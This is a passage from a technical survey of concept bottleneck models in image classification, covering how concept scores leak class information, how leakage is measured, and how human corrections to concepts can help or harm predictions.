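One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores together. Each classifier's confidence is then adjusted to match how often it is right, because overconfidence distorts the result. A classifier's average cross-entropy on test data estimates the entropy of the class given that classifier's inputs. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's cross-entropy minus the second's.

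The estimate can be negative even though the true quantity is always at least zero. A classifier's expected cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, and the classifier with more inputs may overfit and exceed the true entropy by more than the other classifier does.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features per example. A first block of features determined the true concepts, and the remaining features affected only the predicted scores and the class. Enlarging the first block leaves less information to leak, so the estimate should fall. It fell in nearly all configurations, but how steadily it fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the clearest trend. With random forests, the estimate was often negative and sometimes barely changed with the amount of leakage.

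In these tests, they generated the "predicted" scores with a formula. They also ran a preliminary experiment with actual joint CBMs on artificial data, and the estimated leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, as hoped. They have not tested the measure on real images.

This measure would not work on CUB with class-level labels. The 112 true concepts identify every species, so $H(Y|C)$ is 0 and the measure is 0 for every model, however much its individual scores leak. Per-image labels avoid this problem but introduce a different error. If a model averages out the mistakes of individual crowdworkers, its scores will predict the species better than the labels do, and the measure will count the improvement as leakage. CTL, the impurity scores and the F1 gap have the same weakness because they also treat the recorded labels as the truth.

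The table applies three of the measures to small examples. In the fur-and-tail example, both animals have fur and a tail. The order of the two scores shows which animal is in the picture, and the sharpness of the photograph shifts both scores together.

| Example | CTL | $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$ | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black wings" is the only concept, and its score differs for each of the four species | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
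| The same wing score, plus an exact bill score | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat or dog encoded in the order of the fur and tail scores | 0.1 | 1 bit | Undefined |
| Error-free lookup of the species' concepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the bill concept does not change the wing score, but the conditional measure drops from 1 bit to 0 because the true concepts now determine the species. In the fur-and-tail example, CTL is only a tenth of a bit because it is calculated from one score at a time. Oracle impurity cannot be computed there because the true concepts never vary, which leaves nothing to predict. None of the three measures detects an error-free lookup, whose outputs equal the true labels.

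### Training on shuffled concept labels

Another way to test for leakage is to make the concept labels useless and see how well the model still classifies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains each model with the same hyperparameters. Each image gets another image's full set of labels, so the concepts keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another but no longer describe the images. A model that classifies by what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

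On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 892 concepts, chance accuracy is 1%. A hard CBM scored 1.0%, and so did the paper's own model, which also uses binary concepts but represents the dependencies between them. A stochastic CBM, which represents those dependencies through random logits, scored 5.0%. The label-free CBM, a linear design that takes its concept labels from CLIP, scored 65.3%. In a separate experiment with a frozen CLIP encoder, reported in the same paper, it scored 64.8% with correct labels. The meaning of its concepts therefore seems to have contributed almost nothing to its accuracy.

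The hard models fail when labels are random because the best prediction for a concept is then its overall frequency, which is the same for every image. Rounding it gives a constant 0 or 1, which cannot distinguish classes. The label-free CBM passes on continuous scores, and 892 of them can still distinguish the classes even after training on noise, just as random concepts can.

This test does not require estimating mutual information, and its result is easy to understand. However, it measures what a design can do when its concepts are useless, rather than how much a particular model leaks when they are good. In joint training, the result also depends on $\lambda$, because a model with a very small concept penalty can ignore the shuffled labels and use the concept layer as an ordinary hidden layer. A model that relies on a lookup would pass the test, since shuffling destroys the table that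 links each class to its concepts.

### Robots with a missing concept

These measures are hard to check on real datasets because nobody knows exactly what information the concepts lack. *Measuring What Matters* counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, 72 of which used CUB, a dataset with noisy and incomplete annotations. The paper offers two artificial benchmarks. In one, models check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. In the other, which includes the leakage measurements, models classify fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" by their body parts.

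There are 7,680 robots, and a known rule links their parts to their type. One feature that matters is whether the feet are pointy or flat. Each shape comes in five variants, and the training images contain only six of the ten. An annotator who saw only those images might list the six variants as separate concepts and never record "pointy" or "flat". The benchmark calls this concept set "discovered".

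About 40% of the test robots have one of the four unseen variants. All six foot concepts are false for them, so the true concept values do not reveal whether their feet are pointy. Any information about foot shape in their concept scores must be leakage.

The table shows the results for four architectures with the discovered concepts. ProbCBM represents each concept as a random vector instead of a single score, and ECBM is an energy-based model. The last two columns show how accuracy changes, in percentage points, on the robots selected for intervention. One column shows the change when the model receives its own concept predictions rounded to 0 or 1, and the other shows the change when it receives the true values.

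| Model | Task accuracy | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 77.6% | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 85.8% | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 86.1% | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 74.0% | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Among the three models that predict the type from their concepts, those with more leakage are more accurate and benefit less from being given the true concept values. This agrees with what Parisini and colleagues found, but the comparison covers only three models, and the leakage scores come from a single training run.

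Rounding a model's own concept probabilities to 0 or 1 is a useful test for leakage because it leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. The CEM and ProbCBM lose about 18 points, so they must depend on something that rounding removes. Some of that may be legitimate uncertainty, since the test selects robots whose predicted type could easily change, and rounding a concept probability of 0.55 up to 1 hides that the model was unsure.

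The plain CBM loses no accuracy when its concept predictions are rounded, even though its CTL is above zero. Its label predictor learned from true concept values and evidently doesn't use the decimals. The predictor may ignore the extra information that CTL detects, or that information may be in the rounded predictions. For example, a detector for one pointy variant might also respond to an unseen pointy variant, which would be wrong but would still help identify the robot's type.

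The CEM is a clearer case of information that is present but hard to use. A probe fitted to the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet told pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy. Probes fitted to the training robots reached only 30% to 90% on the same vectors, depending on the run. The vectors contain the foot shape, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet cannot reliably use. Before any correction, the CEM correctly classified about 90% of the robots with familiar feet, but only 71% to 83% of those with unfamiliar feet.

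### Why the energy-based model scores near zero

An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to each combination of inputs and outputs, and training makes this number low for combinations that belong together. ECBM has three energies, which measure how well a class fits the image, how well the concepts fit the image, and how well the class fits the concepts. At test time, the model searches for the class and concept values that minimise a weighted sum of the three.

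In this benchmark, the weights are 1 for image and class, 1 for image and concepts, and 0.01 for concepts and class. The predicted class therefore depends almost entirely on the image, so the concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the class, and the leakage scores are close to zero. When *Measuring What Matters* removed concept learning from ECBM's training, the model's accuracy rose by about 8 points.

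Once a user corrects a concept, the weights change to 0, 0 and 3, and the model predicts the class from the concepts only. Its accuracy therefore falls by 6 points even when the "corrections" are the model's own answers.

ECBM has the lowest CTL and ICL leakage scores of the four models, but its concept scores explain its predictions least. A leakage score near zero is reassuring only if the label predictor depends on the concepts. One way to check this is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a probe trained on its concept scores, as in the bypass gap from the CUB audit.

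### When true concept values make a model worse

*Measuring What Matters* also replaced the discovered concepts with three sets that involve no human annotation: the same concepts labelled by CLIP, concepts chosen by a language model, and single words ranked by CLIP. The plain CBM in these tests was the label-free CBM.

| Concepts | Change with own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|
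| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Chosen by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

If a model uses its concepts as intended, replacing its concept scores with the true values should improve its performance. Here the true values reduce performance as much as the model's own rounded predictions do, or slightly more, and the paper concludes that the model relies on information in its scores beyond the concept values. Rounding could reduce performance because it discards the model's uncertainty about the concepts, but that doesn't explain why the correct values fail to make up for the loss.

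Extreme replacement scores may also contribute to the label-free CBM's failure, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The model has no natural score for "present" or "absent", so the experiment set each corrected score to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in training. A label predictor that receives several such extreme values at once may fail because that combination did not occur in training. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* used a milder replacement, the average score of the training images with the same concept label. Revealing all the true concepts still sharply reduced the label-free model's accuracy, while it raised the accuracy of the three models with binary concepts.

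The loss is even larger on real photographs. With 25 species from CUB, a label-free CBM identified 84.8% of the birds from its own concept scores, but only 44.5% after *Measuring What Matters* corrected every concept. A CBM trained on human annotations started far lower, at 39.6%, and rose to 70.6% after the same corrections. These figures come from one training run, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

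## What happens when a person corrects the concepts

A user is unlikely to check all 112 concepts for a bird photograph. More often, she will correct the two or three that look wrong and expect a better prediction. Whether the prediction improves depends on how the label predictor uses the concept scores and on details of the correction procedure that papers often leave to an appendix.

### Which value replaces the score

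For a soft score, the correction is simply 1 or 0. A logit has no such natural value, so Koh and colleagues inserted the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". In a CEM, the correction selects one of the concept's two vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write all three cases as one formula. Let $\mu_i$ be 1 if the user corrects concept $i$ and 0 if she does not. The label predictor then receives

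$$q_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-q_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-, \quad \text{where } q_i = \mu_i c_i + (1-\mu_i)\,\hat{p}_i$$

| Form of the concept | $\hat{c}_i^+$ (present) | $\hat{c}_i^-$ (absent) | Still depends on the image after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0 | No |
| Logit | 95th percentile | 5th percentile | No |
| Embedding | "Present" vector | "Absent" vector | Yes |

Percentile-based corrections work poorly for rare concepts. Some of the 112 concepts occur in only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. For these concepts, the 95th percentile lies near the border between birds that have the feature and birds that lack it, so correcting the concept to "present" inserts an ambiguous logit.

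A person who looks at a wing can name its colour without answering a separate question about every colour. Koh and colleagues therefore sorted the 112 concepts into 28 groups of related concepts and corrected each group together. On the knee x-rays, they first corrected the concepts whose correction had helped most on validation data. On CUB, they picked groups at random because they had used the validation images for training.

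These experiments simulate human correction with a program that replaces the model's predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset. The researchers plot task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts or groups of concepts. This intervention curve runs from the model's ordinary accuracy on the left to its accuracy with every concept corrected on the right. A flat curve may mean that the predicted concepts were already right or that the label predictor ignores them. Because the curve shows average accuracy, it can rise even when corrections cause the model to misclassify some images it had classified correctly.

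### How a correction deletes a code

The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier scores fur at 0.95 and tail at 0.94 for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Its label predictor multiplies the difference between the two scores by 500. Suppose a user confirms that the animal has fur, which sets the fur score to 1.

| Corrected | Cat (fur, tail) | Dog (fur, tail) | Output | Accuracy | Average species loss |
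|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.95 | Right for both | 100% | 0.007 |
| Fur | 1, 0.94 | 1, 0.95 | "Cat" for both | 50% | 12.5 |
| Fur and tail | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Undecided | 50% | 0.69 |

Both concepts were already right, so correcting them only removed the small difference that encoded the species. Correcting only one concept is worse, because the model then classifies every dog as a cat with near certainty instead of giving the two species about equal probability.

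An independently trained label predictor cannot learn such a code, because it sees only 0s and 1s in training.

### The first intervention curves

When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten concepts on the knee x-rays, the typical error of their models fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but best when they corrected all ten concepts. A joint model with $\lambda$ = 0.01, which gives the concepts little weight, got slightly worse when they replaced its concept scores with the true values.

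On CUB, corrections raised the accuracy of the independent and sequential models, though large gains required correcting several groups of concepts. The joint model that passes logits to the label predictor did not improve. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles used to set the corrected logits were the cause, so they tried the joint model that passes probabilities instead. It responded better to corrections but was less accurate without them. Using probabilities also limits how finely the concept scores can encode the species, so the experiment doesn't show whether the logit model failed to improve because of poorly chosen correction values or because of leakage.

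On the x-rays, replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one made corrections less effective, even though both models had similar task and concept accuracy before the corrections. This difference remains unexplained, but it shows that task and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how a model will respond to corrections.

### Choosing which concepts to correct

Correcting concepts in random order wastes much of a person's time. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing which concept to correct next. On CUB, they needed 43 corrections to halve the task error when they chose concepts at random, but 12 when they started with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. When they corrected whole groups of concepts at a time, they needed 11 of the 28 groups with random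 selection and 7 with the other method.

Another method estimates how much each possible correction would change the predicted class, weighted by the model's probability that the concept is present. This was the best practical method on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert concept labels. For $k$ concepts, it runs the label predictor $2k+2$ times, or 226 times for 112 concepts, which still takes little time compared with an expert's review. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images get more, worked better than giving every image the same number.

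As in the earlier experiments, independent training generally made corrections most effective. On SkinCon, Shin and colleagues found that correcting concepts increased the error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts they chose. They suggest that the concept set is too limited and that leakage may be involved. Correcting every concept reduced the task error to zero on CUB but left it around 29% on SkinCon.

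Shin and colleagues also found a fault in the usual procedure on CUB. Koh and colleagues wrote that they corrected a concept only if the relevant part was visible, but their appendix describes setting the values for hidden parts to 0. A black tern with its wings out of view is therefore marked as not having black wings, which is wrong for the species. Shin and colleagues tested the effect on images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting the hidden concepts to 0 raised the task error to more than seven times its initial value. Worse performance after corrections can therefore come from how the experimenter handles hidden concepts and not from leakage.

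### Training with simulated corrections

Most CBMs are trained without corrections, and one remedy is to simulate corrections during training. Let $\ell_S$ denote the species loss on an image after the concepts in the set $S$ are set to their true values, so that $\ell_\varnothing$ is the ordinary species loss.

RandInt, the random replacement used to train CEMs, minimises $\ell_S$ for a random $S$. When a concept is in $S$, the species loss updates only the vector for its true value, so the two vectors learn different roles. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs responded much better to corrections with RandInt than without it, both on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The other architectures they tried did not benefit from RandInt. Hybrid CBMs, which add unlabelled scores to the labelled ones, barely responded to corrections.

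RandInt has two weaknesses, according to *Learning to Receive Help*. It penalises a wrong species equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, and it treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected. The intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM) addresses both. Each training step starts with a random set of corrected concepts, $S_0$. A small network, the policy, then picks between one and six further corrections, one at a time. If it makes $T$ of them and ends at the set $S_T$, the loss is

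$$\lambda_{\text{roll}} L_{\text{roll}} + \frac{\ell_{S_0} + \gamma^T \ell_{S_T}}{1+\gamma^T} + \lambda L_C$$

With $\gamma$ = 1.1 and six corrections, an error after the last correction counts 1.77 times as much as one before the first. $L_C$ is the usual concept loss. $L_{\text{roll}}$ trains the policy to imitate an oracle that is given the true species and always picks the correction that most raises that species' predicted probability. After training, the policy can suggest which concept a person should check next.

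Before any corrections, the IntCEM identified the species correctly in 78.0% of CUB images, compared with 79.0% for a CEM. On CelebA its accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 31.0%. Once corrections began, it was more accurate than the CEM on all five tasks. On CUB, after many corrections in random order, it was more accurate than even a CEM whose corrections the oracle had chosen. Each training pass through the data took about 60% longer than for a CEM.

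The same loss does little for a plain CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that accuracy with soft scores did not improve and sometimes fell. With logits, it improved after many corrections but varied widely between runs. They point out that a correction in a plain CBM replaces the score with a constant, so no error signal reaches the concept predictor through that score. In a CEM, the selected vector still comes from the image, so the error signal passes through it.

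That also favors storing extra information in the IntCEM's vectors, where it survives the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in IntCEMs than in CEMs or CBMs. A model can therefore have a steep intervention curve and heavy leakage if the correction leaves the leaked information in place.

Espinosa Zarlenga later proposed a simpler term, $L_{\text{int}}$, the average species loss with all concepts corrected. It requires one extra run of the label predictor and lengthened CEM training by 10%. Independent training is the extreme case in which the label predictor learns from this term alone. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a large weight on $L_{\text{int}}$ made joint logit CBMs, Hybrid CBMs and CEMs without RandInt respond to corrections, which they had hardly done before.

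### When correcting only some concepts does harm

$L_{\text{int}}$ controls only the right end of the intervention curve. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study the states in between. They define the harm of correcting a set $S$ as the change in average loss,

$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_\varnothing]$$

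and call it partial harm if $S$ leaves out some concepts and endpoint harm if it includes them all.

Espinosa Zarlenga named two conditions under which leakage can be benign. Sufficiency means that a model's side channel contains all the information in the image about the class beyond what the true concepts provide. Localisation means that each concept's contribution to predicting the class is contained in that concept's own score. As their main theoretical result, Verghese and colleagues prove that in models with a side channel, a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding.

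For example, in a medical version of their construction, a severity score is 1 point for a bone spur plus 10 points for a narrowed joint, and only the bone spur is a named concept. The side channel stores 1 if the spur score and the narrowing differ and 0 if they match, so the label predictor must combine the side channel with the spur score to recover the narrowing.

A patient has a narrowed joint and no spur, so the true severity is 10. The model wrongly reports a spur. Spur and narrowing are then both 1, so the side channel holds 0, which indicates that they match. The label predictor therefore infers that the joint is narrowed and outputs 11, which is off by 1. A radiologist then corrects the spur to 0. The side channel still holds 0, so the label predictor infers that narrowing is absent too and outputs 0, and the correction increases the error from 1 to 10.

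If the model misjudges the spur in 1% of patients, correcting it raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. Assigning more points to the narrowing can make this increase arbitrarily large. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representation can guarantee useful corrections without assumptions about the label predictor, so the theorem weakens his position less than it may seem to.

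Correcting only some concepts can also cause errors, because it mixes true and predicted values in combinations that may not have appeared in the label predictor's training data. This can happen even when the concept set is complete, as when the model relabeled the misidentified goldfinch as an oriole after only its wing concepts were corrected.

Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise every step that makes the prediction worse. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts and one more concept $i$, their monotonic loss is

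$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

and the full objective is $L_Y + \lambda L_C + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}} + \lambda_{\text{mono}} L_{\text{mono}}$, divided by the sum of the weights. There are far too many pairs of $S$ and $i$ to try them all, so training samples five for each batch of images, from the first correction to the last. The monotonic loss changes the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictor. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by distorting the concept scores.

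In a synthetic task with five known concepts and two to fifteen hidden ones, 84% of possible correction orders passed through a harmful state when the model was trained with neither extra loss. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ removed the average endpoint harm but not the partial harm. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

The CUB experiments used Hybrid CBMs trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts with per-image labels, with 512 random correction orders tested per model. Concept sets that left more of the species unexplained tended to produce more harm. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced this to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%. Both models predicted concepts slightly less accurately than a model without the extra losses.

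Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in average loss above 0.00000001 as harmful, so even a high percentage can reflect very small harms. The largest partial harm under $L_{\text{int}}$ averaged 0.0054, roughly equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 50% to 49.7%, though the harm may be much larger for individual photographs. They did not report how often a partial correction changed a correct species prediction to a wrong one, which matters more to a user than the average loss.

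The benefits were just as small. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss by only 0.0019, which suggests that these models get most of their information from the side channel. A label predictor that did not use its concepts at all would have no intervention harm and a monotonic loss of zero, so a low harm score is useful only alongside evidence that corrections help.

### The species hidden in the corrections

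On CUB with class-level labels, the program that simulates the user looks up the species of the test image and copies concept values from that species' row. No two species share a row, so the full set of corrections identifies the species, which is why the error in Shin and colleagues' experiment falls to zero. In a plain CBM, the label predictor receives nothing from the photograph once every concept is corrected. The crowdworkers' labels for each image would reveal far less about the species, as the classifiers of Saralajew and colleagues showed.

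A rising curve therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model detected anything, because corrections also help a lookup model that has mistaken the species. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the 22-concept version of CUB without concept loss, but applied $L_{\text{int}}$ by overwriting 22 of its neurons with the true concepts. Its accuracy rose as he corrected more of these neurons. Without corrections, they predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for models trained on concept labels.

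Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their CUB results were optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. Shin and colleagues show that an accurate correction can mislead the model when a bird differs from the attributes recorded for its species. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. For those birds, a correction helps only if it marks the underparts as black. A user who reports the white underparts she sees can push the model towards the wrong species.

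Another test is to set concepts to deliberately wrong values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model which bypasses its bottleneck should respond weakly to both corrections and errors, and finds that a CEM loses less accuracy under wrong values than a model called LDCBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had presented the CEM's tolerance of a few wrong corrections as an advantage, since people make mistakes. The two interpretations are compatible, because the information that protects the prediction from a user's error also makes it less dependent on the concept the user is editing. The test cannot reveal a lookup, because a lookup's label predictor can depend entirely on the concept scores and so respond strongly to both correct and wrong values.

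The knee x-rays give a fairer test of whether corrections help, because each x-ray is labeled individually. The fall in error after two corrections therefore cannot come from copying a fixed set of concept labels for the grade. It still does not show which part of the x-ray produced the original scores.

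## Separate training, binary concepts and exchanged parts

The fur-and-tail code works only if the concept predictor produces a tiny difference between two scores and the label predictor multiplies it by 500. Several remedies are meant to stop the two predictors from working together in this way. They do not measure how much information the scores carry.

### What a larger λ prevents

Havasi and colleagues trained the standard variants on CUB with class-level labels. The last column shows the share of images for which the model predicted all 112 concepts correctly.

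| Model | Species accuracy | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 adds 7.3 points of species accuracy and leaves concept accuracy, in the last column, unchanged. The extra information about the species must be in the exact values of the concept scores, or in which concepts the model gets wrong. Concept accuracy collapses only at 0.01. Choosing the lowest λ that preserves concept accuracy can therefore produce a model that leaks heavily.

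A larger λ penalises distorted scores more heavily, but it does not prevent the class-before-concept shortcut. With class-level labels, a model can lower the concept loss by recognising the species and looking up its concepts, so a larger λ further encourages this shortcut.

### Sequential training in a nested model

Sequential training does not train the concept predictor on the species loss, but the concept scores can still leak information by accident, as in the experiment on odd and even digits. When Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts, their sequential model quickly got worse, as the joint models did, while the independent and hard models improved. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped a sequential model on the same dataset. The results may differ because Koh and colleagues used logits and percentile values, while Havasi and colleagues used probabilities.

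Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared joint and sequential training in a model meant to save users time. They rank the concepts before training. Each next concept is the one with the highest value of

$$I(C_i;Y) - \text{average of } I(C_i;C_j) \text{ over the concepts } j \text{ already chosen}$$

so it should be informative about the species without repeating earlier concepts. Separate linear label predictors then receive the top 8, 16, 24, 32, 64 or all 112 concepts. A user with time to check 16 concepts can use the predictor for 16.

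| Concepts used | Joint training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.2% | 72.1% |
| 112 | 73.2% | 73.8% |

The joint model does worse than the sequential one, although leakage from the species loss should help it, which suggests that this leakage isn't driving the accuracy. Chen and colleagues call the sequential version a "zero-leakage protocol" and attribute the good results with few concepts to the ranking. That explanation is plausible, because the matching label predictor identified 88.7% of the birds after they corrected the top 16 concepts, so the true values contain more than enough information for an accuracy of 72%.

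The term "zero-leakage" is too strong, however, because sequential training blocks only one cause of leakage, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how much information the scores contained. Sequential training also doesn't prevent the model from solving the task by lookup, which is easy here because 32 corrected concepts are enough to identify 98.5% of the birds.

It is less clear why joint training did so badly. Six label predictors sharing one image network may interfere with each other, but a joint model trained with only the top 16 concepts and one label predictor still reached just 65.8%. With all 112 concepts, the sequential version should be equivalent to an ordinary sequential CBM, yet the ordinary sequential CBM in the same paper scored 69.9%, almost four points lower. Training details can evidently matter about as much as the training scheme, which is a reason for caution about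 all of these gaps.

### Restricting the label predictor

An independently trained label predictor never learns to read information encoded in the decimals of the concept predictions. The decimals still affect its output at test time, but only through the weights it learned for the concepts themselves. In the table above, its species accuracy is 1.1 points lower than with sequential training and 2.6 points lower than with joint training at λ = 1.

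It is also possible to keep sequential training and simplify the label predictor. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, learn one row of 0s and 1s, $p_y$, for each species and choose the species whose row is closest to the scores:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \sum_k |\hat{c}_k - p_{yk}|$$

This model weights every concept equally, so it cannot multiply a difference between scores by 500. On CUB it identified 76.0% of the birds, compared with 76.5% for logistic regression on the same scores, so flexible weights added very little accuracy.

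Learned rows can still use a code in the scores. Their training loss falls as the scores get closer to the right row and farther from the others. In the fur-and-tail example, leaving aside the extra penalties on the rows, the loss is lowest when the row for cats is (1, 0) and the row for dogs is (0, 1). With these rows, a difference of 0.01 in the scores is enough to classify both animals correctly. But a person inspecting the rows can see the problem, because the row for cats marks the tail as absent.

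### What binary values change

The hard models of Havasi and colleagues average the class predictions over 200 random draws of 0s and 1s per image instead of rounding the scores. The average still depends on the exact concept probabilities, but each draw contributes a class probability between 0 and 1, so large weights cannot turn a small difference in the concept probabilities into a large difference in the prediction.

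This makes the fur-and-tail code expensive even in joint training. To signal "cat", the model has to draw "no tail" for some cats, which is false. Let $t$ be the probability that it draws "tail" for a cat, and suppose it treats "fur" in dogs the same way. The label predictor is undecided when both features are present and certain when one is missing. It then gives the right animal a probability of $1 - t/2$, and the loss per image is

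$$-\ln(1 - t/2) - \lambda \ln t$$

For any λ of 1 or more, this is lowest at $t = 1$, where there is no code. For smaller λ, it is lowest at $t = 2\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With λ = 0.1, that is 0.18, so the model labels most cats as tailless and concept accuracy drops visibly. With soft scores, the code lowered the loss for any λ below about 65, and every rounded concept was still correct.

Havasi and colleagues also say that hard models predict concepts more accurately. In their table, the hard model gets all concepts right for 68.0% of images, against 48% for the soft models. A likely reason is that they trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for only 60. Leakage cannot be the reason, because the soft independent model trains its concept predictor on the same loss as the hard model, without any influence from the species, and still gets only 48.1%.

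### Predicting concepts one after another

Because a hard model draws each concept separately, it can give the blurred cat or lizard both fur and scales. The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues avoids this by predicting the concepts in a fixed order, each with its own small network that also receives the values already drawn:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

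If the model draws "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to zero.

Corrections take more work, because a user's correction to a later concept may also need to change an earlier one. If the user reports scales, the model still draws fur half of the time, but it weights each draw by the probability it would have given to scales after that draw. Draws with fur get a weight of zero, so only the lizard draws count.

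On CUB, the autoregressive model's accuracy is nearly the same for the species (81.7%) as for all concepts at once (81.4%) because the concept labels are set at the class level. Each species has one row of concept values, so the best possible concept distribution gives each row the probability of its species, $p(y \mid x)$, and gives every other combination zero. Sampling concepts from this distribution is the same as sampling a species and looking up its row. A model of dependent concepts that learns these labels perfectly is therefore a species classifier whose output is 112 binary values.

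The method also helped on hospital records, where this objection is weaker because many combinations of concepts lead to the same class. The task was to predict a patient's early warning score, from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The hard model got the score right 46.6% of the time, the autoregressive one 48.5% and the best soft model 48.0%. These gains are small, and the autoregressive model took more than six times as long as the hard model for each pass through the training data.

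### A side channel with a separate job

When the concept set is incomplete, better modelling of the concepts cannot supply the missing information. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed binary values $z$, 100 of them for CUB, and train the model to maximise

$$\log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big]$$

The second term uses the true concepts $c$ instead of the predicted ones. Training on the species loss can therefore improve $z$ and the label predictor, but distorting the concept predictions would not lower that loss. This differs from the earlier experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which adding an unlabelled score did not stop the labelled scores from leaking information.

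When Havasi and colleagues trained on only some of the concept groups, the side channel closed the accuracy gap to a soft joint model. It can also be switched off. A small network guesses $z$ from the concepts alone, and the model then predicts the class without any extra information from the image. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of the completeness score

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

which is the share of the available class information that the concepts contain. In the four-species example, "black wings" provides 1 of the 2 bits, so the score is 0.5.

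Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel could encode the class and make corrections useless. Eight binary values are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked almost as well as with a full concept set, except for the first one or two groups corrected on CUB. A busy user is most likely to make only those first corrections. Verghese and colleagues later found that partial corrections can do harm in models of this general kind.

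Rounding is also a poor test for leakage in models with a side channel. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), rounding the concepts substantially lowered a plain CBM's accuracy on CUB but hardly affected models with an additional path to the class, possibly because those models relied less on their concepts.

### Stochastic models and the size of a correction

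Autoregressive models need a fixed order of concepts. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removes this need by modeling all the concept logits together with a normal distribution, $\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma)$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ captures which concepts tend to occur together, and the model can learn one matrix for all images ("global") or predict one for each image ("amortized"). The model draws logits from this distribution, turns them into 0s and 1s, and passes only those to the label predictor. Joint training combines a concept loss, a species loss and a penalty on the inverse of the covariance matrix.

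When a user corrects a concept, the model sets that concept's logit to the value within a 99% confidence region that makes the user's answer most probable, then shifts the other logits to match. A higher logit always makes "present" more probable, so when the user corrects a single concept, the new logit is always at the edge of the region, 2.6 standard deviations from the mean.

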